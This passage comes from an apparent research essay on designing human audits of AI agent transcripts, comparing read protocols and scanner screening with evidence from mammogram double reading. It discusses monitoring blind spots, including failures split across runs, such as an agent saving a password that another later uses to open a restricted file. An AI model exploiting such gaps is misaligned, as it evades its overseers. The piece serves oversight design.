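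The second protocol is an ordinary consensus rule that saves 96,000 reads without changing any verdicts, because a third reader can't outvote two who agree. The fourth protocol takes about as many reads and catches 1.6 more failures, since one flag is enough.

Part of that advantage depends on readers' errors being independent. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, where half of the subtle failures are invisible to everyone, the fourth protocol would catch about 7.0 failures and the majority vote 6.5. Voting does better here than it does with independent errors because each reader is more likely than not to notice any visible failure.

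In the screened protocol, a scanner gives every transcript a risk score. The 10,000 transcripts with the highest scores include eight of the ten failures, four conspicuous and four subtle. Reading each of these transcripts up to three times catches 6.6 failures, and reading a random 20,000 of the others once adds 0.3. The audit finds more failures than reading every transcript once would, with half the reads, but 70,000 transcripts retire unread.

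If the score is worse than that, the result can be much worse. The next table shows this, and what happens if the team reads all 90,000 lower-scoring transcripts once.

| Failures among the 10,000 riskiest | Caught if the team reads 20,000 others (49,000 reads) | Caught if it reads all 90,000 others (119,000 reads) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| 1 (no better than chance) | 2.0 | 6.2 |

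With 49,000 reads, the score must place at least three failures in the top group to beat random reading, and at least seven to beat reading every transcript once. The larger version is much safer. If the score is good, it also beats the fourth protocol while using 40% fewer reads.

The total can hide the fact that most subtle failures are missed. If the top group contained all five conspicuous failures and none of the subtle ones, the cheaper version would still catch an average of 5.3 failures, but only 0.3 of them would be subtle.

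### What double reading does for mammograms

Breast screening is a large-scale precedent for these protocols. European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast). Programmes differ in what they do when only one reader sees a problem.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of screening at 33 English centres. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) studied screening in a region of the Netherlands. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) used records from Norway's national programme.

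| | England | Netherlands | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 805,206 | 99,013 | 487,118 |
| If only one reader flags | Arbitration, by a third reader or a group | The woman has more tests | The two readers discuss it, and ask a third if they can't agree |
| Cancers found | 7,055 | 698 | 3,024 |
| Cancers one reader would have missed | 627 (9%) | 82 (12%) | about 350 (12%) |
| Women called back, one reader | 4.8% | 3.0% | not reported |
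| Women called back, two readers | 4.1% | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The Norwegian figure of 350 is an estimate based on the 697 cancers that only one of the two readers had flagged. Either reader alone would have missed about half of these.

In all three countries, the second reader contributed around a tenth of the cancers found. In the running example, the second reader contributes a fifth of the failures (1.5 of 7.5), so a second read may be worth less in practice than the first table suggests.

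Arbitration greatly reduced false alarms. The two English readers together flagged 6.2% of women, but arbitration cut this to 4.1%, below the 4.8% that the first reader flagged alone. The Dutch region had no arbitration, and its second reader added 530 false alarms along with the 82 cancers.

In England, the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller on average (14.2 mm against 16.7 mm for invasive ones) and likely to be less aggressive. Doctors debate the value of finding them, because some might never have harmed the patient. This doubt doesn't apply to audits, because a failure that is hard to spot in a transcript may still be serious.

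The choice of second reader also matters. In an earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading found 37 additional cancers, and two breast specialists among the eight radiologists found 25 of them. Other staff can help too. In Coolen and colleagues' region, the technicians who took the images could raise concerns, and a supervising radiologist called back 22 women whom both official readers had passed, six of whom had cancer.

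A Swedish trial called MASAI tested something like the screened protocol. A model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 had one reader and those scored 10 had two, so about 90% had a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to ordinary double reading (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Sensitivity was 80.5% with the model and 73.8% without it, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, were no more common with the model. Reading work fell by 44% (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

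That is good evidence for using a score to decide how many people read an item, but not for leaving items unread, because every woman's mammogram had at least one human reader. The readers also saw the model's marks on the images, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores alone. A larger trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years is starting in England, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

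An auditor who tests a scanner only on failures that people have already caught could also overestimate how well it works. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of a commercial model gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some interval cancers couldn't have been seen at the time of the scan.

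Breast cancer was also 60 to 90 times as common in these programmes as failures are in the running example, so an audit would have many more false alarms for each real failure it found.

### A rule for audits

These results suggest the following rule:

1. A scanner scores every transcript. The riskiest tenth get up to three reads, and the others get one read each, in random order, for as long as the budget lasts.
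2. The first flag sends a transcript to an expert, who decides whether it is a failure.
3. A transcript that gets all its reads without a flag retires as clean. The team keeps it, along with a record of who read it and what instructions they had.
4. Readers also get planted failures and a random sample of cleared transcripts, mixed in with unread ones.
5. The team reopens cleared transcripts when it discovers a new kind of failure.

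The rule makes it easier to flag a transcript as suspicious than to clear it, because a false alarm takes some of an expert's time, while a missed failure might never be looked at again. Space Warps also accepted many false alarms in its first stage. Marshall and colleagues estimated that only 15% of the images it passed on would contain a lens.

Readers need to know that a slight suspicion is enough to flag an output. Norwegian radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5, and even a 2 ("probably benign") from either reader sends the case to discussion. A similar scale would suit an audit because experts could start with the highest scores.

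Readers should not see one another's verdicts. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covered 1.1 million English women, some of whose second readers could see the first reader's decision. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had flagged her mammogram, the second also flagged it 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they couldn't. Cases that both readers flag can skip arbitration. If the first reader had seen nothing wrong, the second flagged about 2.3% of women either way.

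Under the audit rule, the second reader gets only transcripts that the first reader passed, so the English data give little reason to fear that seeing the first reader's verdict would do harm. But hiding it takes almost no effort, and auditors need independent reads to measure sensitivity. Second reads should look the same as first reads, or readers will guess that someone has already passed the transcript.

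Readers also shouldn't be given the same AI summary or see the scanner's score, since either could lead them all to make the same mistake. Sánchez describes smaller studies in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when a model's suggestion was wrong or the model had missed a cancer.

Planted failures and random rereads measure what the audit misses. Coolen and colleagues warn that people may read differently when they know someone else will check the same item, and planting also guards against this.

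### When to reopen cleared transcripts

An audit tool should let readers change their minds, perhaps by letting them return to a transcript, even a retired one, and add a flag. Space Warps had no "back" button, which Marshall and colleagues say could cause volunteers to miss lenses when they worked quickly.

A team needs to reopen many more retired outputs when it learns of a failure that nobody was looking for. This happened to Anthropic in July 2026, when it discovered that some test machines it had thought were isolated were connected to the internet. The company acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

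Anthropic's first search of old transcripts used an AI agent for speed and missed the set that contained the fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found that set only in August, while preparing material for METR. The much wider search that followed found no other incidents as serious. A team can reopen transcripts this way only if it has kept them and knows where they all are.

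Earlier clean reads are weak evidence that a transcript is free of a new kind of failure, because those readers were not looking for it. The team can treat the transcripts as unread, build a scanner for the new failure, and read the matches first. If the scanner flagged 2% of the 98,000 or so transcripts that one round of reading clears, reading each match once would take about 2,000 reads. The team would also need to read a random sample of the rest to check for failures the scanner missed.

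The same applies if the team changes its definition of a failure or finds that a reader was unreliable. Caesar, the Zooniverse service for custom retirement rules, can ignore answers volunteers gave under an earlier version of a project. An auditor could use a similar filter to discard reads made under old instructions.

Transcripts that a reader flagged and an expert dismissed are worth rechecking before the rest. In Norwegian breast screening, women whose mammograms were flagged and then dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer (one found between screenings) compared with women whom both readers passed. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest offering these women an extra screening after a year. But 81% of interval cancers occurred in women whom both readers passed, so rechecking only the dismissed flags would miss most of them.

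### Can experts keep up with the flags?

The fourth protocol escalates about 4,000 transcripts to find 7.5 failures, or about 530 for each failure. Mammogram arbitration has a much higher yield. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports that one English service found 128 cancers in 5,635 arbitrations, or one for every 44.

Even so, the experts do much less work than the readers. If an expert spends an hour on each transcript, 4,000 escalations take 2.5 working years. The 198,000 reads, at ten minutes each, take about 21 working years.

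Majority voting might not save the experts much work, either. It produces few escalations in the first table because readers there raise false alarms independently. If all the false alarms came from the same suspicious-looking 4% of clean transcripts, as in an earlier example, the majority vote would send about 2,000 clean transcripts to experts instead of 118, and the fourth protocol would send about 3,000.

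A second reader can make a backlog easier to manage by helping to set its order. Suppose the team reads everything once, then a different person reads the roughly 2,000 flagged transcripts. About 45 would get a second flag, including, on average, 4.5 of the six failures caught. Experts could review those 45 first and the rest later. The second reader couldn't dismiss any transcripts, because those with only one flag would include the other 1.5 failures.

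The greater danger is flag fatigue. An expert who has dismissed 500 flags in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly, and readers whose flags never lead to anything may stop raising them. The first table assumes that experts never dismiss a flag too quickly.

Norway's results suggest that they sometimes do. Experts there dismissed about 75% of the cases that only one reader had flagged, and 340 of those women had a cancer diagnosis within two years. If all of these cancers had already been visible, the experts would have dismissed about a third of the cancers that only one reader had flagged. The true share is probably lower, since some may have developed later or in the other breast.

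In the running example, two independent readers would both flag 4.5 of the 7.5 failures, and only one would flag each of the other three. If experts dismissed a third of those three, the fourth protocol would catch 6.5 failures. That is still more than the majority vote would catch, but the experts' mistakes would cancel two-thirds of the benefit of a second read.

The experts' queue in an audit is already almost entirely clean, so it needs more real failures rather than the ordinary items Zooniverse suggests mixing in. The team should plant some failures there too and tell the experts afterwards whether they were right. Readers could get the same feedback, which would show them that some flags matter even if most of their own are false alarms.

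### Failures spread over many transcripts

Some failures don't appear in any single transcript. For example, an agent might save a password in one run, and another agent might use it a week later to open a file it shouldn't. If each step looks like normal work, every reader could correctly call both transcripts harmless, and no number of extra reads would reveal the problem.

Caesar could help with part of this because it lets a research team link a new item to earlier ones, then combines the answers for all of them. One project does this when the TESS space telescope photographs the same patch of sky again. An auditor could link runs that involve the same task, user or computer.

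But combining two "clean" verdicts gives another "clean" verdict. Readers would also have to record what they saw, such as "saved a password" or "opened a restricted file", so that software could look for suspicious combinations. The team would need to know in advance which details to record, and a new kind of failure might depend on details nobody thought to write down.

Alternatively, the team could treat a group of linked transcripts as one item and have a person read them together. If ten runs take ten times as long to read as one, the team can check only a tenth as many groups as single transcripts, so it would have to choose groups by risk. It would also need to plant failures that span several runs, because readers' success with single transcripts doesn't show how well they can connect events across transcripts.
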